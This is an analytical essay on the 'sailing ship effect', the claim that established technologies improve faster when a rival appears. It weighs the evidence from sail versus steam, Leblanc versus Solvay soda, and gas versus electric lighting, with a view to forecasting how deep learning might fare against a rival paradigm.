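# Do established technologies improve faster when a rival appears? The evidence and its use in forecasting AI

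## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

The sailing ship effect is a claimed pattern in which an established technology begins to improve faster because a new one has appeared that could replace it. The name comes from nineteenth-century merchant shipping. Steamships began to appear in the 1820s, yet builders went on launching larger and better sailing ships for the rest of the century. Several historians and management scholars concluded that the threat from steam had spurred these improvements. Others think that later writers inferred a cause that the historical record doesn't show.

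The incumbent is the established approach that most users and producers rely on when a rival appears. The rival is a new approach, based on a different principle or design, that could take over the incumbent's uses. A contest between them can end in displacement, where the rival replaces the incumbent; in extension, where the incumbent keeps its place by improving; or in absorption, where the two merge into a hybrid, as the petrol engine and the electric motor did in hybrid cars. The crossing time is the time until the rival's performance overtakes the incumbent's.

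In AI the incumbent is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It is also a paradigm, a technical approach together with the shared designs, methods and problems that guide work on it. It depends on complements, the other products and skills a technology needs to work, such as specialised chips and software. Anyone who forecasts that a rival will displace deep learning has to assume something about how fast deep learning will improve in the meantime. If incumbents improve faster under threat, a forecast that merely extends the old trend will give too early a date for the rival to overtake deep learning.

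### Where the idea came from

The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan described the pattern in *Inventing the Ship* (1935). He found it paradoxical, though logical on inspection, that sail flowered just before its extermination, and thought the flowering was "partly vouchsafed by her supplanter, the steamer". Later definitions tend to omit the "partly". W. H. Ward named the pattern in a short 1967 article, where he wrote that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship arrived than in the previous 300.

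The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg brought the idea into economics in 1972. *The legend about sailing ship effects* (Sick, Nienaber and colleagues, 2016) credits him with giving it a precise economic meaning, through several cases in which innovation in an old technology sped up after a competitor appeared. In 1976 the management scholars Cooper and Schendel published a study of 22 firms in seven industries. *Path dependence & path creation* (Pearson, 2016) quotes their finding that in every industry the old technology kept improving and reached its technical peak after the new one arrived. Some of this literature uses the name "last gasp" instead.

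Howells (2002) later made the sceptical case in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*. The paper lists four sets of authors who had treated the effect as a significant source of innovation, re-examines two of the standard examples, and concludes that the effect is probably rare if it occurs at all. Howells also suspected that the history of one technology replacing another is easy to misread as evidence of the effect. Even De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2021), who find the concept useful, observe in *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* that people had taken the effect for granted instead of defining it.

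### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that sail improved after steam arrived could mean only that sail kept improving. It could also mean that sail's improvement accelerated, with the yearly percentage rate rising above its earlier trend. Or it could mean that sail improved faster because of steam. Only the last claim is the sailing ship effect, and much of the evidence offered for it supports a weaker claim.

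Cooper and Schendel found that the old technology reached its highest point after its rival arrived. This would happen even if nobody reacted to the rival, because a technology that never gets worse peaks at the end of its development, and the rival that replaces it must arrive before then. The finding rules out the idea that incumbents stop improving once a challenger appears, but it doesn't show whether they improve faster.

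Ward's remark sounds much stronger, since it compares two periods. Whether it implies acceleration depends on the arithmetic of compound growth. Let performance start at 1 and grow at a constant yearly rate g. Over the first 300 years it gains (1+g)^300 − 1. Over the next 50 it gains (1+g)^350 − (1+g)^300. The later gain is the larger one whenever

(1+g)^50 > 2 − 1/(1+g)^300.

At the relevant rates, the last fraction is tiny, so the condition is almost equivalent to performance doubling in 50 years, or growing about 1.4% a year.

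| Constant yearly growth | Level after 300 years (start = 1) | Gain in the first 300 years | Gain in the next 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 19.8 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| 1.4% | 64.8 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| 2.0% | 380 | 379 | 643 |

Above the threshold, Ward's remark can be true of a technology whose rate of improvement never changed. It will be true of almost any technology that improves at modern rates, and a chart of one on an ordinary scale will always seem to shoot upward near the end. Plotting the logarithm of performance removes this illusion, because constant percentage growth then appears as a straight line.

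Ward's remark may still describe a real acceleration, though. Growth of 1.4% a year for 300 years multiplies performance about 65 times, and a ship of 1820 was certainly not 65 times as fast as one of 1520. If speed had doubled over those 300 years, it would have grown by about 0.23% a year, and another 50 years at that rate would have added only a quarter as much speed as the previous 300. Matching the earlier gain in 50 years would have required growth of about 0.8% a year, roughly three and a half times the old rate, so on that measure the remark does imply acceleration. If Ward was instead counting separate inventions, the compound-growth arithmetic does not apply, and the comparison depends on how completely historians recorded the small inventions of the sixteenth century. The remark is hard to use until someone specifies what improved and in what units, and even then it does not show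 what caused any acceleration.

### Four reasons why a measured rate might rise

Deliberate response is extra effort firms put into the incumbent technology because of the threat. Adner and Snow (2010) call this "racing" in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*.

Spillover occurs when the incumbent improves through ideas, parts or materials developed for the rival. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, call the flow of knowledge from the new technology to the old "spillback". They observed it among carburettor makers that built hybrids during the shift to a new technology.

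A selection effect occurs when the incumbent's average performance rises because the uses it served worst have switched to the rival, even if no single product has improved. This can happen when a firm follows the strategy Adner and Snow call "retreat", repositioning the old technology among its possible users instead of trying to outperform the new one.

Shared outside causes, such as growing trade, cheaper metal or a new regulation, can speed up the incumbent's improvement whether or not a rival exists. Sick and colleagues, who looked for a rival's effect in patents on car propulsion, admit that it remains difficult to separate from the effects of regulation and fuel prices.

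Scholars disagree about which of these count as the effect. Howells's definition requires "deliberate acceleration", and Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, likewise define the effect as intentional improvement prompted by the new technology. *The hybrid dilemma* (2025), a study of car powertrains, distinguishes two versions, "try harder" and "spillovers". The wider definition, which includes spillovers, suits a forecaster better because the crossing time depends on whether the rival's arrival raises the incumbent's rate of improvement, and spillovers can raise it without deliberate effort. Shared outside causes don't count under any definition. Selection is harder to classify. The rival does cause it, but it is a change in who uses the incumbent, so a forecaster who wants to know what the incumbent can do in a given task should exclude it.

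Intentions still matter for predicting whether the pattern will repeat. A deliberate response requires firms with money at stake in the old technology, while spillover requires knowledge or parts that work in both technologies. A historical case driven by one mechanism is therefore weak evidence about a new case where only the other is possible.

### The test

A fair test starts from the incumbent's average yearly growth rate before the threat became credible and its average rate afterwards. The difference is the acceleration. The next step is to find a similar technology that faced no rival over the same years, compute the same difference there, and subtract it:

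effect = (incumbent's rate after − incumbent's rate before) − (comparison's rate after − comparison's rate before).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose the incumbent's growth rises from 1% to 2.5% a year, while growth in a comparison technology with no rival rises from 1% to 2%. The incumbent's growth rose by 1.5 percentage points and the comparison technology's by 1 point, so the estimated effect of the rival is half a point.

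The subtraction is particularly important for nineteenth-century cases. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) asked how the growth rates of technologies had changed over time, a question earlier work had not examined critically. The steamship arrived close to the 1830s. If many technologies began to improve faster around then, a simple before-and-after comparison would make steam look like the cause of a change that also occurred in trades where steamships never competed.

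Good comparison technologies are scarce. A candidate has to be similar enough to the incumbent to be affected by the same outside causes, and it should have followed a similar trend before the rival appeared. But technologies that similar are also the most likely to borrow from the rival or lose some uses to it. If that happens, the comparison technology's improvement includes part of the rival's effect, and subtracting it removes too much. Most of the historical literature makes no such comparison, so a finding that the incumbent improved faster should count only as suggestive.

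A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real effect. Mature technologies often slow down as they approach a physical limit. Filatrella and De Liso include this slowdown in their simulation of two competing firms. Under their equation, a unit of research spending halfway to the limit produces about 37% of the improvement it produced at the outset, and at three-quarters of the way only about 5%. An incumbent approaching its limit would have slowed without a rival. If it keeps improving at the same rate after a rival appears, the comparison will show no effect even though the rival may have had one. This is another reason to want a comparison technology, preferably one of about the same maturity.

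The same simulation shows why the assumed baseline matters. In Filatrella and De Liso's graph, the incumbent's response delays the crossing and raises the level of performance at which it happens. But in their model, a firm without a competitor spends nothing on research and its product never improves, so any improvement after the rival arrives is acceleration by construction. Real incumbents were usually improving already, and the historical question is how fast they were improving before the rival arrived.

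Even if the rival caused the acceleration, the established technology's makers may not have responded deliberately. Showing that they did requires evidence about their decisions, such as research budgets that rose after the threat appeared, letters or minutes in which managers gave the rival as their reason, or new designs aimed at the uses under attack. Improvement that relied on the rival's own components would suggest spillover. To rule out selection, the analyst has to track performance within a fixed use, such as ships of one class on one route, rather than average across whichever uses remain.

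### The date and the measure

The test needs a date at which the threat became credible, and that date is seldom obvious. Filatrella and De Liso date the start of the contest between sail and steam to the first steamships of the 1820s. *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) dates steam's ability to handle long-distance freight to the early 1860s. These dates are about 40 years apart, and the choice between them can reverse the result.

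Suppose an established technology improved by 0.5% a year until 1830 and by 1.5% a year after that. An analyst who dates the rival's threat to 1825 and compares the 20 years on either side finds that growth rose from 0.5% to 1.25%. Another who dates it to 1860 finds growth of 1.5% both before and after. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because of the date chosen. The disagreement about real ships is partly about such dating, since Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, argues that sail modernised before steam had become an effective competitor.

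Both choices are defensible, but each can distort the result. Firms can respond to a threat they foresee, so a late date may put some of their response in the "before" period. An early date, such as that of a prototype that threatens nobody, makes improvements that incumbents made for other reasons look like responses to the rival. It is best to fix the date before looking at the incumbent's performance, using only evidence about the rival, such as its first sales in the incumbent's main market or the year its costs became competitive there. Repeating the calculation with neighbouring dates then shows how much the answer depends on the date chosen.

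The choice of measure can matter just as much. A sailing ship might improve in speed, cargo capacity, the number of crew it needs or the cost of moving a ton of freight, and these need not accelerate together. Damásio and Mendonça use the average tonnage of British merchant ships from 1865 to 1914. This is reasonable because larger hulls carry cargo more cheaply, but it also counts the growth of very large steel sailing ships as progress, although they note that these ships were hard to manoeuvre and to protect in storms. And if owners replace their smallest sailing ships with steamers first, the average tonnage of sailing ships rises even if shipyards build no new ones. The series also begins after the date they give for steam's arrival in long-distance freight, so it has no "before" period. They test instead whether past changes in one kind of ship help to predict later changes in the other.

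Patent counts, which Sick and colleagues use, have a different problem. A rise in patents on petrol engines is fair evidence that firms were trying harder to improve them, but it doesn't measure how much better the engines became. When an old technology is near its limits, patenting can rise while the yearly gains shrink, because each improvement takes more effort.

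## Did steamships make sailing ships improve faster?

Sailing ships kept improving after steamships appeared in the 1820s, and on some routes they became much faster. The evidence that steam caused this is weak, though. British sailing ships had begun to speed up about 40 years earlier, and researchers who have used statistics to study the question disagree about whether steam made any difference.

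### When steam became a threat

Steamships replaced sailing ships slowly, starting on the shortest routes. Engineers first tried steamboats on rivers and lakes, and owners then used them as ferries and tugs. Damásio and Mendonça recount that British builders had settled on a standard design with an iron hull and a screw propeller by the 1850s. *The evolution of new combinations* (Mendonça, 2023), a doctoral thesis on British steamships, dates the switch from wooden paddle steamers to iron screw steamers to between the late 1830s and the late 1840s.

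Coal limited how far a steamer could profitably go. In the 1850s steamships often gave up as much as 40% of their cargo space to fuel, according to a history cited in *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025). More efficient engines freed much of that space in the 1860s and 1870s. The paper traces the change using records of ships arriving at Barcelona from other European ports. Almost all the steamers arriving in 1860 had come about 500 kilometres, but by 1880 many had come 2,000 to 4,000.

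The route to Australia was among the last on which steamships replaced sailing ships. *Sailing Ship Technology, Navigation and the Duration of Voyages to Australia, 1848-85* (Hatton, 2024) explains that steamers had to travel about 5,000 nautical miles east of the Cape of Good Hope without a coaling station. By the 1860s steamers could match the voyage times of sailing ships on this route, but they cost more to run and mainly carried mail, valuable goods and passengers who could afford a cabin. Poorer emigrants mostly travelled on sailing ships until the 1880s, and sailing ships still carried some Australian wool at the end of the century. The early steamers on the route also had a full set of sails, and some ran their engines only when the wind was unfavourable.

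For a time, steamships created work for sailing ships. As *The collier problem* explains, early steamers burned too much coal to carry it economically to distant coaling stations, so sailing ships had to deliver it. An owner who ordered a better sailing ship in those years might have been responding to the demand for coal deliveries rather than to competition from steamships.

Steamships therefore threatened different trades at different times. The owner of a small sailing ship trading in the Mediterranean could lose business to steamers in the 1840s, while an owner in the Australian emigrant trade was fairly safe until much later.

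### Two opposite conclusions about the same ships

Mendonça combined quantitative evidence with a systematic review of maritime history, and concluded that the sailing ship effect is absent from the case it was named after. The argument is that competition from steamers can't have prompted builders to modernise the sailing ship if they did so before steamers could compete with it. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, carried out a new statistical analysis of the same contest and did find the effect. They describe a technological battle of about 60 years that led to unexpectedly large advances in sail.

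These conclusions may disagree less than they seem to, because they depend on when the contest began. Steam won in the 1880s, so if the contest lasted 60 years, it began in the 1820s. The fast sailing ships of the 1850s then fall in the middle of it, and it's natural to see them as a response to steam. If the contest began only when steamers could carry freight across oceans, in the early 1860s, those ships came before it.

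Mendonça's thesis makes the late date harder to defend. If iron screw steamers were already maturing in the 1840s, especially in the cargo trades, builders may have improved sailing ships because they expected competition from steam. However, measurements of ships can't show what builders expected.

### What the tonnage models tested

Damásio and Mendonça tested statistically whether changes in one kind of ship followed changes in the other. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (2018) covers 1814 to 1865, and their 2022 paper covers 1865 to 1914. Both papers use the yearly growth in the average tonnage of British sailing ships and of British steamships. They also include the growth of British GDP, because shipbuilding rises and falls with the economy.

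Their first test is linear. For sailing ships it amounts to fitting this equation:

sail growth this year = constant + a × (sail growth last year) + b × (steam growth last year) + c × (GDP growth last year) + error.

If b clearly differs from zero, knowing what happened to steamships last year helps predict what happens to sailing ships this year, even for someone who already knows the recent history of sailing ships and the economy. Economists call this Granger causality. Despite the name, it doesn't establish causation, because two series with a common cause can pass the test without either affecting the other.

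Damásio and Mendonça estimate b at −0.003 for 1814 to 1865 (standard error 0.046) and −0.054 for 1865 to 1914 (standard error 0.103). Both estimates are well within two standard errors of zero, so by the usual rule of thumb neither is evidence of an effect. The estimate for the earlier period is fairly precise, with a range of about −0.10 to 0.09 at two standard errors either side. Anywhere in that range, if steamships had grown ten percentage points faster in one year, sailing ships would have grown at most about one point faster or slower in the next.

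The linear test could still miss the sailing ship effect entirely. Suppose the threat of steam had raised the growth of sail from 1% to 2% a year and kept it there. The extra percentage point would appear in the constant, and b could still be zero, because b measures only whether the ups and downs of sail follow those of steam a year later. A one-year lag is also short, because builders need time to design and launch a better ship, and one year's launches change the average of a large fleet only slightly.

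After the linear test found nothing, Damásio and Mendonça turned to a Markov chain model, which can pick up less regular relationships. It works in three steps:

1. They sort the years into five equal groups by growth, from very slow to very fast, and do this separately for sail, steam and GDP.
2. They count how often each group follows each other group. For example, they count how often sail had a very fast year after steam had had a slow one. This produces three tables of probabilities for sail's next year, based on the previous year's growth in sail, in steam and in GDP.
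3. They combine the three tables, giving each a weight, and choose the weights that best fit the actual sequence of years. A large weight on the steam table means that last year's growth in steamships helps to predict the group that sail falls into this year.

For 1865 to 1914, the weight on the steam table is 5.47, with a standard error of 1.96, so it is almost three standard errors from zero. The weight on sail's own past is 4.66, with a standard error of 2.57, which is not statistically significant. Damásio and Mendonça conclude that sail was following steam and no longer building on its own earlier progress. For 1814 to 1865, they found roughly the reverse. Past changes in sail helped to predict changes in steam, with a weight of 10.28 and a standard error of 4.71, but they found no significant influence of steam on sail. In their view, steam took the lead from sail around the 1860s.

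The numbers support this story less well than the summary suggests. The weight on steam was 7.94 in the earlier period, larger than the statistically significant 5.47 in the later one, but it was not significant because its standard error was 4.98. The two weights differ by about 2.5. If the estimates are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 5.3, so steam may well have had the same influence on sail in both periods. The 2018 paper did not detect an influence in the earlier period, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

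### Why would only one test find a link?

The relationship may exist but not be linear. Suppose that sail had either a very fast or a very slow year after each very fast year for steam, and grew at an ordinary pace after other years. If sail's average growth were the same after both kinds of year, the linear test would find nothing, while the Markov model would detect the pattern. This would be an odd sailing ship effect, however, because the claim is that progress in steam made sail improve faster, which should show up in the average.

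The weight of 5.47 also doesn't show whether sail sped up or slowed down. It is positive whenever the steam table helps to predict sail, whatever pattern the table contains. It would be positive even if fast years for steam had usually come before slow years for sail, as they might if shipyards moved their best workers from sail to steam. The table of probabilities would show the direction, but the paper reports only the weights.

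Chance may also account for part of the result. The steam table has 25 cells, and there are fewer than 50 year-to-year steps between 1865 and 1914 to fill them, or about two per cell. Some cells will look informative by luck, and because Damásio and Mendonça choose the weights using the same years, that luck tends to push the weights upwards. All twelve weights in the two papers, including those on GDP, are positive, ranging from about 4.5 to 10.3. One could check for this effect by shuffling the steam years into random order many times, refitting the model each time, and counting how often a weight reaches 5.47. Neither paper reports such a check, so I'd treat the result as a hint.

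*Damásio and Mendonça themselves point to a common cause.*

They note that new hull materials and framing methods made both steamships and sailing ships larger. If shipyards used iron, and later steel, to build bigger steamers and applied the same methods to sailing ships a year or so after, sail would follow steam in the data even if no sailing ship owner was worried about steam. Controlling for GDP does not remove this effect. It would be spillover if yards learned the methods by building steamers. If cheaper metal would have transformed both kinds of ship anyway, it would be the result of a shared outside cause. Selection could also produce the same timing if owners retired their smallest sailing ships in good years for steam.

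### British ships were getting faster before steam

Records of individual voyages avoid some of these problems because they measure how well a ship did its job. They also go back to before steamships.

Kelly and Ó Gráda (2019), in *Speed under sail during the early industrial revolution (c. 1750–1830)*, used daily logbook entries from British, Dutch and Spanish ships. Climate researchers had collected about 280,000 such entries to reconstruct past weather over the oceans. Each entry records the ship's position and the strength and direction of the wind. Kelly and Ó Gráda calculated speed from the change in position between days, and compared days with similar winds to separate the effect of better ships from that of better weather.

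British navy and East India Company ships became considerably faster in moderate to strong winds after the 1770s. *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2017) estimated that East India ships became nearly a third faster between 1750 and 1829. Their average speed rose from 3.4 to 4.4 knots in a moderate breeze and from 4.5 to 5.9 knots in a fresh breeze. A later version of the study, *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2018), used a more flexible statistical method and raised the estimated gain to about half.

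The 2017 and published versions also explain the rise in speed differently. In the 1780s owners began to cover hulls with copper plates, which kept off weeds and barnacles. The 2017 version argued that copper probably mattered little, since a smoother hull should help most in light winds, where speeds had barely improved. The published version credits copper with starting the rise and attributes later gains to better sails, rigging and hulls. Iron brackets and bolts replaced wooden ones, and a single flat deck replaced the older stepped design. These ships flexed less in heavy seas and could safely carry more sail. So builders were already using more metal to improve sailing ships decades before they could have learned to do so from steamships.

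This progress was uneven across countries. The speeds of the Dutch and Spanish ships stagnated, and the Dutch East India Company's voyages to Asia became only about 10% shorter between 1595 and 1795. Ward compares the 50 years after steam with the previous 300. Averaging over those 300 years mixes a long period of slow progress with the rapid British gains at its end, which makes the years after 1820 look like more of a break than they were.

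The sailing packets that carried the British Post Office's mail across the Atlantic improved gradually from the 1750s. Around 1820, private American packets began to compete for passengers and freight, and crossing times fell sharply. By about 1840, packets could sail roughly 50% faster than in 1750. Competition may well have contributed, since the American captains usually owned a share of their ships and depended on a reputation for speed. But they were competing with other sailing ships, at a time when most steamers still worked on rivers and short crossings.

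Sailing ships also improved in ways other than speed. *Shipping in the London coal trade, 1700‒1860* (Solar, Dunn and Kane, 2023) studied more than 40,000 voyages and found that the output per worker of sailing ships grew rapidly but irregularly. Ships made more voyages a year with smaller crews, and carried more coal for their size. Some of the gains came from changes on land, such as wagonways that let coal reach the ports more evenly through the year. When progress comes in bursts, one will sometimes follow a rival's arrival by coincidence, so comparing growth before and after a single date can mislead.

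### Voyages to Australia

The strongest evidence that sailing ships continued to improve after 1850 comes from Hatton's study of 311 voyages that took government-assisted emigrants from Britain to Adelaide between 1848 and 1885. These ships sailed without stopping, so voyage length is a good measure of performance. The average voyage shortened by about five and a half days per decade, from roughly 104 days at the start of the period to 84 at the end.

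Hatton then tested whether changes in the ships could explain this. In a regression with only the season and year of departure, voyages became 0.54 days shorter each year. Controlling for the port of departure and each ship's size, age, rig and hull material reduced the trend to 0.23 days a year. Adding hull shape, for the 265 voyages where the dimensions were known, reduced it to 0.08 days a year, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Shape had the largest association with speed. Ships at least five times as long as they were wide, Hatton's rough definition of a clipper, arrived about a week sooner than otherwise similar ships.

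Better navigation also contributed. From the middle of the century, captains bound for Australia increasingly sailed far to the south, where the distance was shorter and the winds stronger. Hatton studied this using a second set of almost 300 voyages to Melbourne between 1854 and 1862, whose positions an observatory director had copied from the ships' logs. Clippers were about eight days faster on this route, and roughly a third of their advantage came from the course they took. Storms in the far south could break masts and tear sails, so a captain needed a strong ship to take full advantage of the shorter route.

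Several causes unrelated to steam could explain why such ships appeared when they did. Under the old British tonnage rules, port dues depended on a ship's length and breadth but not its depth, so owners could save money with deep, narrow, flat-bottomed hulls, which sailed badly. A new rule based on volume removed this incentive, although it became compulsory only in 1855. In 1849 British builders lost some of their protection from foreign competition. The Australian gold rush of the early 1850s created a sudden demand for fast passages, and owners moved fast ships onto the route and ordered new ones.

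Steam may still have had some influence. Hatton did not test for it, and a shipowner could have had both gold seekers and steamers in mind. But the timing of the clipper boom can be explained without steam. In 1956 the historian G. S. Graham, whom Hatton quotes, attributed sail's survival, its "incredible defiance of the Industrial Revolution," partly to better sailing ships but chiefly to the long delays in developing an efficient marine steam engine.

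### Arrivals at Barcelona

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied Barcelona, where steam arrived much earlier. They collected records of nearly 70,000 voyages to the port between 1795 and 1915 from a local newspaper that listed arriving ships, sampling about one year in five. For voyages from European ports, they calculated speed by dividing the estimated length of the shortest sea route by the time the ship took.

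The average speed of all ships rose from about 2 knots to 7.5 over the nineteenth century. Almost all of this came from the switch to steam, and sailing speeds hardly changed. Among voyages from the same port, in the same month and year and under shipmasters with the same surname, steam cut the journey time by about 70%. Correcting for the possibility that owners chose steam when speed mattered most lowered the estimate to 61%.

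Sailing speeds stagnated on the short routes to Barcelona, where steam became a threat first, while voyages on the long route to Adelaide came to take about a fifth less time. If the threat of steam had made builders improve sailing ships, the clearest gains should have come on the short routes. This is the closest the shipping evidence comes to comparing ships that faced a rival early with ships that faced one late, and it counts against the idea that steam made sailing ships improve faster.

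The Barcelona ships are hard to compare with the emigrant ships in Hatton's sample, however. Sailing ships arriving at Barcelona in 1825 averaged 47 tons, against 888 tons for the emigrant ships, and clipper design may have offered little to a small coastal trader. Coastal ships had been slow to improve even before steam. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues cite speeds of 2.2 to 3.0 knots for seventeenth-century England and Wales, and 3.3 knots for southern England in the mid-nineteenth century, the latter from *Speedier delivery* (Bogart, Dunn and colleagues, 2020). If steamers took the urgent cargoes and left coal and grain to sailing ships, the average sailing speed at Barcelona could also have stayed flat even while individual ships improved. Owners on short routes may also have decided that a faster sailing ship wasn't worth building when steamers cut journey times by more than half.

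### How much depends on the date and the measure

Taken together, the studies show that British sailing ships were improving well before steamers could compete with them on the oceans, and that they kept improving afterwards. The dispute is about whether the pace changed, and the voyage records give a rough idea of how easily the answer can change. The table converts the changes in these records into constant yearly rates, treating a shorter voyage as a higher speed. The Sydney figures are averages for emigrant ships that Hatton quotes from related work.

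| Ships and measure | Period | Change | Yearly improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East India Company ships, speed in similar winds (Kelly and Ó Gráda) | 1750–1830 | up by a third to a half | 0.4–0.5% |
| Emigrant ships to Sydney, voyage time (Hatton) | about 1839–1859 | 125 to 101 days | 1.1% |
| Emigrant ships to Sydney, voyage time (Hatton) | about 1859–1879 | 101 to 87 days | 0.7% |
| Emigrant ships to Adelaide, voyage time (Hatton) | 1848–1885 | 104 to 84 days | 0.6% |
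| Sailing ships to Barcelona, speed (Galofré-Vilà and colleagues) | 1795–1915 | hardly any | about 0% |
| Sailing ships to Barcelona, average tonnage (Galofré-Vilà and colleagues) | 1825–1915 | 47 to 175 tons | 1.5% |

If steamships became a threat in the 1820s, the comparison is between the East India ships and the Sydney voyages of the next half-century. Improvement roughly doubled, from 0.4–0.5% a year to about 0.9%, which looks like a sailing ship effect. If the threat began in 1860, the comparison is between the two Sydney periods, and improvement slowed from 1.1% a year in the first to 0.7% in the second.

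Neither comparison is reliable. The first compares East India Company ships with emigrant ships on a different route. The second may exaggerate the early gains, because ships in the late 1830s often stopped at the Cape and later ones seldom did. If these stops added an average of eight days to the earlier voyages, the two Sydney rates would be equal, and improvement in sailing ships would have neither slowed nor accelerated after 1860.

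At Barcelona, the answer depends on how improvement is measured. Sailing ships barely got faster over the century, but their average tonnage grew by about 1.5% a year. Tonnage is a reasonable measure for an owner who wants to carry grain cheaply, and speed is a reasonable one for an owner who carries emigrants or mail.

If researchers agreed on a date and a measure, they could probably settle whether sailing ships began to improve faster. That would not show whether steamships were the cause, because cheaper iron, the new tonnage rules and the gold rush all came in the same few decades.

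## Do the other well-known examples hold up?

Most of the other well-known examples are no better supported than the sailing ship one. Historians and management scholars have told similar stories about horse-drawn carriages, steam locomotives, iron making, British coal and several chemical processes. In some of these cases the incumbent clearly improved after the rival arrived, but there is usually no earlier rate of improvement to compare with, or no evidence that the rival caused the change. Gas lighting comes closest to a real example, but a university chemist made the key invention, and other pressures on gas could explain why the industry adopted it.

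### Howells's two cases

A 2000 working paper by Howells attributes to Rosenberg the view that the effect is significant and widespread enough that economists should rethink their assumptions about how competition works. To test this view, Howells re-examined the two supposed model cases, sailing ships and the alkali industry, and found the effect in neither. A brief review of two further cases supported the same conclusion.

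According to Sick and colleagues, who disagree with Howells, Howells argues that what firms did in both industries can be interpreted in other ways. Howells also considers it irrational to respond to a new technology by putting more money into the old one, and doubts that the firms intended to do so.

The point about evidence is the stronger of the two, since several things besides steam could explain why sailing ships improved. The point about motive proves less, because a firm that owns specialised factories and can't tell which technology will win may have good reasons to improve what it already sells. Sick and colleagues argue similarly that a carmaker's existing plants, know-how, loyal customers and complements, such as filling stations, can make it rational to keep working on combustion engines.

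### Soda

The alkali was soda, which makers of soap, glass and dyes needed in large quantities. Nicolas Leblanc's method of making soda from salt dates from 1791, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Salt of the Earth*. Leblanc factories gave off hydrochloric acid gas and left heaps of waste containing sulphur. Ernest Solvay's rival process used ammonia and was cheaper. Caveman Chemistry's *Solvay (Ammonia)* dates Solvay's first production to 1864.

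In the usual account, Leblanc soda makers responded to the rival Solvay process by improving their own. Sicilia's *Nicolas Leblanc* credits two improvements with extending the dominance of Leblanc soda. The Deacon process of 1868 turned the waste acid into chlorine for making bleach, and the Chance process of 1882 recovered the sulphur. Caveman Chemistry also presents the Deacon process as part of a fight against Solvay.

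Deacon's process came four years after Solvay began production, and five years after the Alkali Act of 1863 required British works to cut their emissions of hydrochloric acid gas by 95% (Flavell-While, *Nicolas Leblanc*). Even if Solvay had never built a factory, works that had to capture the acid would have had an obvious reason to look for a way to sell it.

The date of the threat is uncertain too. Solvay's process was in use on the Continent in the 1860s, but Brunner, Mond, the British firm that used it, became a serious competitor only in the 1880s. If the threat began then, the Deacon process came too early to be a response, unless its inventor foresaw the threat. Flavell-While dates the process to 1874 instead of 1868, which is closer but still too early. The Chance process fits better, since it arrived just as Brunner, Mond was expanding, but recovering sulphur from the waste heaps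 would have been worth money even without a rival.

The career of Ferdinand Hurter, a chemist at one of the largest Leblanc firms, also fits an earlier start to the improvements. According to *Ferdinand Hurter* (1998), a doctoral thesis, he joined Gaskell Deacon in Widnes in 1867 and spent 30 years improving a wide range of its processes. The thesis describes those years as the most successful in the history of the Leblanc industry. Because they overlap almost exactly with Solvay's rise, they provide good evidence that the incumbent kept improving. But the firm already employed a trained chemist in 1867, so it may have been applying science to an industry that had used little of it, rather than responding to Solvay.

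It's also unclear what improved. Suppose a factory spends £10 making a ton of soda and sells the by-products for £3, so the soda effectively costs £7. If a new process raises the by-product income to £4.50, the soda costs £5.50, even though the factory makes it the same way as before. A rise in the price of bleach would have the same effect without any new process. The advantage from by-products also depended on the lack of a better source of chlorine. By the turn of the century, Sicilia notes, electrolytic methods of making chlorine and caustic soda had overtaken both the Leblanc and the Solvay process.

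The clearest response to Solvay was a merger in 1890, when 45 Leblanc firms formed the United Alkali Company, largely because of Brunner, Mond's growth. They hoped to save money on administration and distribution. These manufacturers felt threatened, but that doesn't show their technology improved any faster.

### Gas light

The threat to gas lighting is easier to date, and gas lighting improved much more. Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* describes tremendous interest in electric lighting in the late 1870s, when it began to look commercially viable, and an investment boom in Britain in 1882. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and others had developed a practical light bulb by 1879.

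A few years later, the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach invented the gas mantle, a mesh that glows white when a gas flame heats it. A history of lighting from Open Book Publishers puts the older gas flame at about ten candlepower and the mantle at six times the light of older gas lamps. Cities adopted it widely after 1885. According to Hannah's *The Global Supply of Lighting in 1900*, Paris and London were the best-lit cities by 1900 and favoured gas, while electricity was still comparatively unimportant in homes everywhere.

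Gas lighting probably did improve faster after 1879. The sixfold gain works out to 8.9% a year over the 21 years from 1879 to 1900, or 2.0% a year over the 90 years since gas lighting came into general use around 1810. The rate before 1879 looks like zero because there is only one figure for the old flame, but that is too low. *Artificial Gas and Electrical Lighting Systems Are Developed* describes how a lamp design by Ami Argand had already made gas light brighter. Still, to match the mantle, earlier burners would have had to improve sixfold in about two decades, and nothing suggests that they did.

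It's less likely that electric light caused the mantle's invention. *Gas light enters cities*, a history of gas lighting, traces the mantle to Auer von Welsbach's chemical research at the University of Vienna, and a university chemist doesn't have an old product to defend. It's also hard to argue that gas engineers borrowed the idea of a glowing solid from Edison, because the idea was older than the light bulb. William Sugg History's *William Sugg & Co* dates limelight, the light of heated lime, to the 1820s, and notes that inventors had widely demonstrated and patented lamps that heated platinum wire.

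The case is stronger for an effect on adoption. Gas companies could have ignored the mantle, and the fear of losing customers to electricity may have persuaded them to promote it. To show this, a historian would need evidence that companies adopted mantles sooner in cities where electric lighting was spreading. Gas companies also faced competition from kerosene. American petroleum had revived the oil lamp in the 1860s, and Hannah considers the kerosene lamp the most important modern source of light in 1900. Electric lighting was most common in cities where incompetent regulation of gas had made electric lighting profitable, so the quality of regulation also affected how well gas competed.

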